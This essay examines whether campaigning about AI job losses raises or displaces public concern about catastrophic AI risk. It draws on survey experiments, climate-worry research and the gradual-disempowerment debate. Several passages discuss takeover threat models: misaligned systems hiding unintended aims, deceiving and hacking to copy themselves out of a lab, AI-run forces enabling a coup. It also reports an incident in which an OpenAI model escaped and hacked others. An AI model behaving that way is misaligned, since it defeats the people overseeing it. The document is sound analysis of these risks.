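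Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in content but not in tone. Each participant read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. In February, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The researchers came to suspect that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

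The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these probabilities upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four would appear significant by chance, on average, even if there were no real effects.

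| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
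| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only three of the ten changes pass the threshold, and all three are increases. In February, the headlines about extinction also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm, by nearly two thirds as much as they raised the existential rating. This spillover shrank when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test in June. None of the effects is large, since a rise of 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 is only 7% of the range.

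The one sign of crowding out is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed the threshold. After reading about extinction, participants in that experiment thought immediate harms were less serious but, if anything, more likely. Extinction may have made bias and job losses look small by comparison. The fall is weak evidence because it did not recur in June, when more people took part and each rated every statement instead of one per category. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that talking about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to present ones.

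A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people in the United States excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, the readers thought much worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts hardly changed. The data were about seven times as probable if those views had not changed as if they had. Oddly, the result was inconclusive for fear of losing control of AI, which is much closer to the articles' subject. The researchers had no comparison group for these readers, and they asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which may have obscured any change.

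### From jobs to catastrophe

A campaigner who starts with jobs needs worry about job loss to increase worry about catastrophe, and these experiments do not test that. A story in which AI escapes human control implies that AI is extremely capable, so readers can easily infer that it could do their work. A story about a company that replaces its call centre with a chatbot implies much less capable AI. Some readers will think that the chatbot does the work badly and that the company chose it because it was cheap. They can expect to lose their jobs to AI and still find the idea of it overpowering humanity sillier than before.

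Hoes and Gilardi could have examined this direction, since they also asked people who read about immediate risks to rate existential ones. They plotted those ratings but reported numerical effects only for the existential headlines. Their data are public, so anyone could calculate the missing figure. It would be at best a rough guide to the effect of worrying about job loss, because the immediate headlines dealt with threats such as discrimination and misinformation, and a reader worried about deepfakes may react differently from one worried about wages.

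Other researchers have used messages about jobs but did not measure fear of catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that everyday concerns create demand for wider AI policy, but their message test did not examine this. In the experiment in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2,440 American adults read about the rapid development of AI, with shorter or longer timelines. Their concern about unemployment rose only modestly, and their support for retraining or a universal basic income hardly changed.

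This is bad news for anyone who hopes to frighten people about jobs and let the fear spread. It matters less to campaigners who use jobs as an entry point, because they can rely on worry people already have. They need to hold people's attention until the conversation turns to catastrophe. Most of the effect would then come from the discussion of catastrophe, which the UC Merced experiment did not include.

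*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious political statement warning that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or none. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and wrote down two arguments. The warning raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and mentions of job losses by 12.1 points.

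The written arguments are useful because people chose their own subjects. But the 12.1-point increase could have come from people who would otherwise have written little, or from people who would otherwise have mentioned some other danger. Battiston and colleagues put other objections to AI in a separate category. A fall in that category would suggest crowding out, but the category is too general to show whether concern about catastrophe in particular was crowded out.

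A direct test would randomly assign people to a message about jobs, a message about extinction, a message that moves from one to the other, or no message. Researchers would then ask everyone about catastrophe, and again a month later. If 45% of people were concerned to begin with, as in YouGov's April 2026 poll, each group would need about 4,400 people for an 80% chance of detecting a change of three percentage points. Each group would be almost as large as Hoes and Gilardi's whole June experiment.

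### Why one worry might feed another

Without that test, the answer depends largely on which result seems more likely beforehand. One reason to expect spillover is that people who learn of a new danger in something rarely decide that its other dangers are smaller. Someone who hears that a solvent causes cancer does not worry less about it catching fire. By the same reasoning, worries about AI usually reinforce each other, and a person who has one has more reason to take the others seriously.

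Some critics of extinction warnings now partly agree with this view. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once argued that the warnings were a distraction, said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He did not think the warnings had distracted individuals or harmed the coalitions campaigning about present harms.

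The reasoning has exceptions, and several of them matter for jobs. In one, a campaigner lists several dangers and opponents answer only the one they find weakest. If a campaigner argues from unemployment to extinction, an opponent can reply that past technologies created more work than they destroyed, then treat the whole warning as refuted without having discussed extinction. Opening with job loss is riskier than it looks, because economists disagree about AI's effect on employment and the campaigner may have to win that argument first.

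Remedies can also conflict. People who mainly fear that a few companies will hold all the power may want to spread powerful AI widely, which alarms people who fear that nobody can control it. Someone who has both fears still has to choose whether to support spreading it. An official who dislikes one campaign about AI may also dismiss every other campaign that seems connected to it.

The most important exception is limited space, which can let one worry crowd out the other without anyone becoming less afraid. Most of the evidence for this comes from research on climate change.

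### Climate change and the finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber developed the finite pool of worry hypothesis in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. The 2008 recession seemed to support it. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier research which found that the recession displaced concern about climate change, and that people expressed this by doubting whether the problem was real or serious.

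The recession is an uncomfortable precedent for using job loss to raise concern about catastrophic AI risk, because economic hardship pushed aside concern about a more distant danger, climate change. Climate Policy's *How to engage people with climate change in times of COVID-19* (2020) describes an analysis of more than 155,000 survey responses from 28 European countries between 2008 and 2017. Concern about climate change tended to fall in hard times, and rising unemployment in particular could bring a steep short-term drop.

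AI differs from climate change in two ways that make crowding out less likely. First, climate change did not cause the unemployment in Europe, so people out of work had no reason to connect the two, whereas AI could cause both job losses and a catastrophe. Second, voters may have feared that climate policy would eliminate jobs, which would have given the unemployed a motive to doubt the science. Workers who fear being replaced by AI lack that motive to doubt its dangers, because slowing it down might save their jobs. However, the European figures concern actual unemployment, and a campaign that works while most people have jobs might stop working once many have lost them.

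The pandemic gave researchers a clearer test, because it brought a new and overwhelming worry within weeks. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020. People rated climate change as serious as before on three of four measures. On the fourth, which asked how serious it was for "you and your family", the average rating fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. Three months into lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world than Covid-19, while 33% thought the reverse.

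*Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), which Weber co-wrote, also used the pandemic as a natural experiment, in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. People who worried more about one tended to worry more about the other, and the belief that the two were related did not fully explain this. An earlier poster on the research (Sisco, 2020) made the stronger claim that "worry begets worry". But anxious people worry about most things, which could explain the correlation without one worry causing the other. The finding that worry about climate change did not fall as the pandemic spread is more solid.

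Other researchers have found that concern about climate change did fall during the pandemic, and that it falls during wars. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, which covers young people's mental health, calls the evidence mixed. To reconcile the results, Evensen and colleagues suggest that by 2020 climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, which it had not been in 2008. If so, extinction from AI is in a weaker position than climate change was in 2020, since the dip in concern about it in late 2024 does not suggest a permanent worry.

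### Front pages, grants and laws

Public attention to climate change did fall during the pandemic. Web searches for climate change rose sharply after Greta Thunberg's speech to the United Nations in September 2019, but by the following summer searches on environmental issues had dropped to new lows, according to CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020). Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets with a location that contained the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. Sisco and colleagues distinguish between a finite pool of worry and a finite pool of attention. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* finds limited evidence for the first, but the second may well exist.

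Those Twitter figures are shares, and shares can mislead. The number of climate tweets would have stayed level if people had tweeted a little more than twice as much overall during the lockdown. The same arithmetic applies to AI. If news outlets run T stories about AI and a share s of them concern catastrophe, the number about catastrophe is

T × s.

Suppose an outlet runs ten AI stories a week, two of them about catastrophe. Layoffs then make AI a major subject, and the weekly total rises to 20 while catastrophe's share falls from 20% to 12%. The number of catastrophe stories still rises, from 2 to an average of 2.4 a week. If the total had risen only to 12, the number would have fallen to 1.44. So job loss can dominate AI coverage while coverage of catastrophe grows, provided job loss draws enough attention that would otherwise have gone to unrelated subjects.

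Interest in existential risk does not seem to have diverted attention from AI's current harms in 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that year's charge of distraction largely unsupported, citing Grunewald (2023), who found that policymakers and the public had not neglected current harms while interest in existential risk rose.

Several events of that year support this. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Google searches for most of the best-known critics of AI's present harms held steady or rose. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled. However, foundations can take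 months to settle a grant, so a few months were too short for a change in priorities to show fully in their budgets.

The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits less well. The organisers had explained that other bodies were already dealing with bias and automation, but the summit had only four round tables on risk. Three covered subjects related to existential risk, leaving one for present harms, which covered democracy, human rights and fairness.

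*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes distraction in individuals from the diversion of funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the first but leave the second open. The events of 2023 partly fill that gap, and they suggest that these resources grew overall by more than they shifted between present harms and extinction. But extinction was then the new concern, while present harms already had laws, agencies and established campaigns behind them. Job loss, by contrast, is the more established concern. Employment has ministries, unions and official statistics in almost every country, while preventing extinction by AI has very little of the kind, so merging the two subjects puts the smaller one at greater risk.

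### Leicht's prediction about labour politics

Leicht builds on that imbalance in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* (February 2025), arguing that labour market issues "tend to swallow any issue they become a part of". He gives three reasons. Voters notice job losses, their own and other people's, and the news reports unemployment figures prominently. Voters also care, since how secure they feel at work affects how they vote. And politicians know what to do with the subject, because parties have campaigned on jobs for generations and have policies ready.

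He thought the first question at political press conferences on AI might then be about jobs rather than China or safety, and the first headline about a new AI system might be about which industry it would hit next. Any other concern would then have less chance of a headline, a question or a bill. As an early sign, he pointed to the press conference for Stargate, a $500 billion computing project, where executives promised enormous changes to science and productivity and reporters repeatedly asked about employment.

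Job loss can take attention away from extinction risk without making anyone less afraid of it. A senator might become more worried about extinction and still spend the whole hearing on layoffs, because that is what constituents write about. Blumenthal's 2023 exchange with Altman shifted to jobs in this way, on a small scale. So even well-designed experiments on individual worry cannot settle whether Leicht is right.

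The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected at the time that software developers were already automating much of their own work with little opposition. Leicht replied that the tools of early 2025 were not yet good enough to displace many people, and that better tools would bring the reaction. Mowshowitz also thought that the arrival of AI more capable than humans would matter far more than the politics of job loss. Leicht answered that politics would decide which safeguards were feasible before then.

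Later evidence counts against the strong form of Leicht's prediction, that parties might take up the issue even before job losses became widespread because it was such an easy one. Battiston and colleagues reported in March 2026 that AI and automation still did not feature prominently in party platforms or parties' social media posts in Europe or the United States. They suggest that parties look for issues that divide voters, which this one does not yet do, and that parties may think it too early to commit themselves while the effects on workers are so uncertain. These findings make Leicht's third reason, that politicians find the subject convenient, look doubtful. His first two have more support, since nearly two thirds of respondents wanted politicians to intervene and many gave job losses as a reason.

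The warnings of September 2026 are also evidence against the prediction, because fear of extinction could evidently still make news without being tied to job loss. When Quinnipiac introduced its poll that month, it mentioned rogue AI agents and competition with China, two of the subjects that Leicht expected concern about jobs to push aside.

But his argument depends mainly on most people knowing someone who has lost work to AI. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, only about 13% of Americans said they did. If that figure reached 50%, reporters and legislators would have far stronger reasons to ask about jobs first, and a campaigner who had taught the public to think of AI as a threat to employment would have made it easier for them to leave out catastrophic risk.

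## Whether losing work leads to losing control

Campaigners who draw people in by talking about job loss need an honest way to connect it to catastrophe. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for such a link in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system rebelled, because companies and governments would no longer need people.

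### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument with two reasons why institutions serve people. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. Kulveit later argued in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that institutions mostly suit humans because humans are extremely useful to them.

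Their everyday example is a cup of coffee. Someone in a rich country can buy one because farmers, hauliers and baristas all gain by supplying it, and because the customer has money, usually from another useful job. Most transactions likewise have people on both sides. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century.

The first step is that AI replaces labour. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. AI might be able to do that work too. Companies that require human oversight of every decision would then lose business to companies that do not. An employer who wants a second human expert has to wait years for someone to train, but can copy an AI expert for the price of the computing. Students also have less reason to learn a skill that AI may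 soon have, so employers will find fewer skilled people even if they would prefer to hire them.

Companies then need people less. Wages fall, and strikes lose force when employers can carry on without the strikers. Boycotts also matter less once ordinary customers account for a small part of total spending. Industries that people avoid on moral grounds can staff themselves with AI. Workers' savings may matter less too. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which automation erodes wages, which makes workers' savings less valuable as a source of investment. Under certain conditions, the economy in the model stops relying on those savings altogether.

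Governments would also depend less on their citizens if AI replaced workers. A government funded by income tax has reason to keep its citizens educated and productive, and it would have less reason to do so if its revenue came from AI companies instead. Some oil-rich states can similarly ignore citizens because they do not need their taxes. Governments have had to worry that soldiers and police might refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising, and automated forces would remove that worry. *The Intelligence Curse* also argues that powerful states and companies would "no longer have an incentive to care about regular people".

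Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in what the economy produces and what the state does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to feed and house themselves in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Food might become unaffordable even if entertainment were almost free.

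Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments might not step in before that, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and a country that held back would fear falling behind its rivals. By the time most people objected, they might have no effective way to strike, vote or revolt. The argument needs this last step because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, more automation is an existential danger only if people lose both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it.

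In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, because the remaining human work is scarce and valuable. Wages collapse later, but before automation is complete. If the model is right, people would have the least reason to complain about their pay while they still had the power to act, so job losses might not raise the alarm in time.

### Money without power

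Whittlestone used this argument to answer whether job loss and extinction are as different as they sound. She wrote that if AI did almost all the work, people might become so irrelevant that they had little control over the resources they need to survive. She says this assumes that AI will do most mental work better than people, that companies will automate most valuable work, and that people will not keep high-level control over the AI systems running the economy. She considers all three assumptions debatable but reasonable.

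The third assumption matters most because the first two imply only that people would have little work, and it takes the third to conclude that they would also have little control.

Her main criticism of the usual debate is that proposals such as universal basic income would give people without jobs enough money to live on but no power. Suppose two households each receive $60,000 a year, one in wages and the other from the state. The first can strike or find another employer, and its employer loses something if it leaves. The second depends on a government that can cut the payment and needs nothing from the household. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that redistribution in general makes the state, rather than the economy, responsible for protecting people, and gives the state economic leverage over its citizens.

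Pensioners are a reason to doubt that losing work leads to losing control. Most of them do no paid work and many live largely on state payments, yet politicians court them because they vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that would let AI systems hold assets through a kind of corporation, likewise expects humans to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But today's pensioners live in countries that still need their children and grandchildren to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Nobody has seen how long votes would continue to matter in a country that didn't need any of its people to do these things.

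Which jobs matter most also depends on whether the worry is lost income or lost control. If it is income, protecting a translator matters about as much as protecting a tax inspector on the same salary. Whittlestone suggests that some work, in politics or infrastructure for example, may matter more because it helps humanity as a whole keep control. The unemployment rate is therefore a poor measure of lost control. A country could automate its army, courts and senior civil service with hardly any effect on unemployment, or lose a million jobs in advertising and retail and remain as democratic as before. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking other measures, including the share of GDP that AI produces and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

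### The dispute on LessWrong

Some people who fear AI catastrophe think unemployment has very little to do with it. In a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many of them discuss the subject, one user noted that ordinary people mostly fear losing their livelihoods to AI, while people on the forum mostly fear that AI will kill everyone, and see automation as a source of wealth and free time.

The author thought the public had a point, because existential risk comes from humans ceasing to be useful. On this view, society looks after people largely because they produce things of value. If humans stayed competitive at most tasks, AI systems would want to trade with them or enslave them, and would have no reason to kill them or let them starve.

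Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, objected that people can be worse than AI at every task and still have work, because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade when each does what it gives up least to do. He thought the danger was conflict, because AI systems would want control of the world's resources and humans would not want to hand it over. He wrote that calling this unemployment would mean calling wars and violent revolutions unemployment too, since enemies could also, in theory, trade with each other.

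Habryka added that people who own land could live from it however cheap AI labour became, provided that AI systems respected their ownership. He did not expect superhuman systems to do so, because humans own nearly everything, many would refuse to sell, and much stronger systems would find it easier to take what they wanted. Such systems could also do more with the Earth if they did not have to keep it habitable.

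Others in the thread complicated both positions. One pointed out that many retired people are happy without jobs, so the thing to fear is falling income. Another argued that the police would need AI to keep up with criminals who use it, so property rights would depend on somebody having built AI that the police can trust.

The author's account also has a gap, as the word "enslave" shows, because being useful has often kept people alive but not free. Habryka's account is less useful to campaigners, because it implies that people worried about jobs have noticed the wrong feature of the technology. Which account is closer to the truth depends partly on economic claims that both took for granted.

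### What an hour of work is worth

Suppose an AI can do an hour of a person's work for $0.10. No employer will pay the person $10, or even $0.50, for that hour, so the wage cannot stay above about $0.10 an hour. At that wage, a person could not pay for food and shelter that cost $5 a day, because earning $5 would take 50 hours.

Comparative advantage does not prevent this. Suppose a machine costs $1 an hour to run, and the machine and a person can each do two kinds of work.

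| | Machine, in one hour | Person, in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 100 hours of human work | 1 hour of human work |
| Care work | 10 hours of human work | 1 hour of human work |

The machine is ten times as productive as the person at care work and a hundred times as productive at translation. If the person takes over an hour of care work, this frees six minutes of machine time, enough for translation that would take the person ten hours. Total output rises, so the person should do the care work, as the principle predicts. But six minutes of machine time cost $0.10, so no one would pay the person more than that for the hour.

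*On comparative advantage and AGI* says that comparative advantage shows who should do which task, "not what anyone gets paid". It gives the example of horses, which still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but whose numbers have fallen by 40% worldwide since 1890 and by 90% in Europe.

The economist Noah Smith gives the best reply in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything but still thinks most people could have well-paid work. In his example, an AI can use the same amount of computing power to produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in that hour, but hiring the human still makes sense because using the AI as a doctor means giving up $2,000 of engineering.

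In the table, this would mean a higher price for machine time. If engineers and everyone else competed for machines until an hour cost $1,000, ten hours of care work would cost $1,000 too, and a carer could earn up to $100 an hour. So the figure of $0.10 assumes that computing is both very productive and very cheap. Smith thinks computing may stay scarce however much of it companies build, partly because chip factories keep getting more expensive. He makes an exception for resources that people and AI both need, such as energy and land. If AI companies bid these up far enough, humans could end up like the horses, so he favours legal limits on data centres.

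Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks that shared resources will decide the matter in the end. He uses a standard formula in which output Y depends on technology A, labour L and capital K:

Y = A × L^a × K^b.

The wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is

a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b.

Suppose labour's share (a) is 0.6 and capital's share (b) is 0.4. If AI workers increase the supply of labour tenfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%. If capital also increases tenfold, wages return to where they started. But some resources, such as land, do not grow with investment. If land has a share of 0.1 and b drops to 0.3, the same tenfold growth in labour and capital leaves wages about 21% lower, and technology would have to improve by 26% to make up the loss. Barnett expects rapid invention to do that for a while and then run into physical limits.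 He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about wages but a more pessimistic one about power. In its model, AI can eventually do all valuable work, and the supply of computing grows without limit. Each worker's wage settles at or below the value of the computing needed to replace them. Average wages are higher than before, but they stop rising with the economy, and workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

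Suppose wages total $60 trillion in a $100 trillion economy. Wages then double, while the economy grows a hundredfold to $10,000 trillion. Everyone is paid twice as much, but labour's share of the economy has fallen from 60% to 1.2%. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. It could happen with everyone still in work, so unemployment is one route to losing power but may not be a necessary one.

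### Land, shares and the people who enforce the law

As Barnett stresses, people have income besides wages, including dividends, government payments and charity. We can illustrate this with three people who can each work 2,000 hours a year in the earlier world where an hour of human work is worth $0.10.

The first person owns nothing and earns $200. The second has $100,000 in shares that pay 5%, so receives $5,000 in dividends as well, and would receive $50,000 if AI made the companies ten times as profitable. The third owns a farm that needs 2,000 hours of labour a year, and can hire machines to do that work for $200 and keep the harvest. Cheap labour therefore makes the second and third people richer, even though it ruins the first.

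Many people are in the first position. One participant in the LessWrong thread said that the poorest 55% of people own about 1% of the world's capital. The TIME essay *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* suggests giving everyone a piece of AI to own and control, arguing that owners would have real power while everyone else could only hope for a basic income.

But shares are worth something only while courts uphold ownership and the police enforce the courts' decisions. An owner who faced a 2% chance each year of losing everything to theft, fraud or confiscation would have about a 36% chance of still having it after 50 years. Someone whose labour is worth $0.10 an hour could not recover from such a loss by going back to work, as people with wages can.

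The economic argument therefore leads to a question about force. Owners are safe if the people or machines that enforce the law keep protecting them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments will automate enforcement and lose their reasons to protect citizens. Habryka fears AI systems that no enforcement can restrain. A campaigner can honestly move an audience from wages to this question, because anyone who asks how they would live without a salary will eventually have to ask who guarantees whatever replaces it.

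### Who would lose power

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the fullest published criticism of gradual disempowerment, Tom Davidson accepts much of this but denies that it ends with all of humanity losing control. He argues that if wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied systems could keep those wages low, and governments could tax them at more than 50%. He thinks the likely result is that a small number of people become extremely powerful. A commenter on the *Gradual Disempowerment* post on LessWrong also thought the argument was more robust as a warning about concentrated power.

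Davidson cannot see how the heads of the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies would lose control unless their AI systems were misaligned, that is, pursued aims their owners did not want. With trustworthy AI advisers, these few people would see what was happening and could agree to stop it. He guesses that every human losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He also doubts that people should keep every decision for themselves, since a well-aligned AI might be less selfish and more competent than they are. Because humans would lose power slowly, he thinks they could study the process and respond as it happened.

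Defenders of the original argument answer that owning something and controlling it are different. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has no say in how the government spends it. An AI system that faithfully served a ministry or a company might likewise serve the institution while the people nominally in charge had no say in what it did. The analogy illustrates this end state well but the route to it poorly, because the way English kings lost their powers looks more like a violent takeover than gradual administrative drift. Parliament's side fought a civil war and executed Charles I, and James II later lost his throne.

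Davidson found one version of the argument more convincing than he had expected. In it, some 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete for customers who like flattery. People gradually come to believe that an AI's own projects are as worthwhile as theirs, and they dismiss advisers who warn them. Those who refuse on principle to use such systems lose their share of the economy. Nobody seizes power in this scenario, but it requires AI systems that are somewhat misaligned. Davidson suspects that this partial misalignment would not last, because the systems would either help correct it or become dangerous in the ordinary way.

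Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In reality, people interpret events and act on them, sometimes before they happen. Customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could alone cause mass political conflict.

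Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that competition would defeat it. Jedlička's objection still has force, because campaigners are trying to influence whether people resist in time. If warnings about jobs led voters to keep people in charge of armies, courts and large companies, the scenario would not come true, but describing it would still have been worthwhile.

The difference between all of humanity losing power and all but a few thousand people losing it may not matter much to a listener with an ordinary job and modest savings, but it affects what a campaigner can honestly claim. Both Kulveit's side and Davidson's support the claim that mass automation could take political influence away from most people. The further claim that automation alone would take control away from every human being is far more speculative.

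### Catastrophe at full employment

Many of the catastrophes that campaigners fear do not depend on anyone losing a job. An engineered pandemic could start during full employment. A misaligned system would need great skill at planning, deception and hacking to copy itself out of a laboratory and attack its developers, but it could do so before companies installed it in offices and shops.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread use of AI, through job loss, to people being unable to afford basic necessities, and treats this as one of several kinds of risk. The table shows how far widespread use of AI also leads towards other kinds.

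| Danger | Connection to job loss | What someone convinced about jobs has still to hear |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Strong: people lose influence largely because nobody needs their work | Why income payments might not restore power, and why the loss could be permanent |
| Extreme concentration of wealth and power | Strong: income moves from workers to owners | Why elections and taxes might fail to correct it |
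| A coup with AI-run forces | Partial: it depends on automating soldiers, police and officials, who are a small part of the workforce | Why a refusal to obey orders has protected people until now |
| A series of smaller crises that together bring society down | Partial: economic disruption is one of several causes | How manipulation, surveillance and attacks on security add to it |
| Sudden takeover by a misaligned system | Weak: the same general abilities make both possible | Why a system might have aims its makers did not intend, and why they might be unable to stop it |
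| An engineered pandemic | None | How AI could help someone make a dangerous pathogen |
| A large cyberattack | None | How AI finds and exploits weaknesses in software |

The fourth row describes a scenario by Kasirzadeh, one of two that Jedlička examines in detail. The list is weakest on sudden takeover and engineered pandemics, which many campaigners fear most and which are the usual examples of how AI could kill nearly everyone.

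The order of events is uncertain too. Sterri and Skjelbred's plan for a workers' revolt assumes that mass automation will come before systems that could kill everyone. *Technological unemployment AI vs most important century AI* argues that it would be odd if AI overtook people in all low-skill work decades before it overtook them in high-skill work, and that by the time AI can do everything a low-skilled worker does, its "wild sci-fi" effects may be the bigger concern. Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds gradual disempowerment highly plausible, warns in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that things could go wrong earlier, faster and more dramatically.

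The Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped and hacked others, is a small example of losing control before widespread job loss. When it came to light, few Americans knew anyone who had lost work to AI. A campaign that waited for mass unemployment before discussing loss of control would have missed it.

Still, a person who believes that AI could do nearly every job has accepted one premise of the argument about sudden takeover, that AI could become more capable than people at almost everything, including the work of soldiers, security engineers and the researchers who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. A story about AI making copywriting cheaper will not persuade anyone that AI could become that capable.

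Even with a better example, the argument from job loss to loss of control lacks two premises: that such systems might pursue aims their makers did not intend, and that nobody could switch them off. Redundancies do not make either more likely. A chatbot that replaces a call centre usually does what its owner wants, and the owner can cancel the contract. To support these premises, the campaigner has to explain how companies train these systems, why training can produce aims that nobody chose, and why a capable system might hide them.

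## Whether talking about jobs makes the warnings more credible

Most people cannot check for themselves whether training might give an AI system aims that nobody chose, so they have to take somebody's word for it. Supporters of starting with jobs hope that the subject will make campaigners easier to believe. People may trust a campaigner who takes their present troubles seriously, or whose earlier predictions about jobs came true.

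Forecasters can't build a record of accuracy by predicting extinction, because no one would be left to give them credit if they were right, and until then each year without a catastrophe seems to count against them. Job losses would come in time for people to notice who had predicted them. But people would also notice if the losses didn't come, and US unemployment is 4.0% eighteen months after the best-known forecast of AI job losses.

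### Care and accuracy

Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003) distinguish trust from confidence in *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model*, a study of how people judge the risks of electromagnetic fields. People trust those who seem to share their values, and have confidence in those who have performed well before. A campaigner who shows concern for workers is asking for trust in this sense, while one who points to correct forecasts is asking for confidence.

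Whether speakers gain more credibility by seeming caring or knowledgeable may depend on who they are. In *The Determinants of Trust and Credibility in Environmental Risk Communication* (1997), Peters, Covello and McCallum found that companies gained the most credibility when people thought they cared, while citizens' groups gained the most when people thought they were knowledgeable. They explained this by arguing that speakers gain credibility when they defy a stereotype. People already expect a citizens' group to care, so showing more concern adds little. If the same holds for AI, an executive has more to gain than a volunteer from talking about laid-off workers, and the volunteer would gain more by showing knowledge. However, the public may also doubt that a campaigner cares if it sees them as a technologist with rich donors.

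Trust is also easier to lose than to win. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Paul Slovic asked students how different pieces of news about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. They said bad news would change it more than good news would.

None of this research was about AI, and the message test that put jobs first did not measure whether people believed the messenger. Talking about jobs could plausibly earn trust by showing that the speaker cares, but this is untested. The accuracy of job forecasts is easier to examine.

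### What the forecasters predicted

On 28 May 2025, Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push the unemployment rate up to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. This is Axios's paraphrase of what he told the outlet. If the period applies to both the job losses and the rise in unemployment, it runs from May 2026 to May 2030. The forecast can't be strictly refuted because it is worded as something that "could" happen, but most people who remember it will probably remember it as a prediction.

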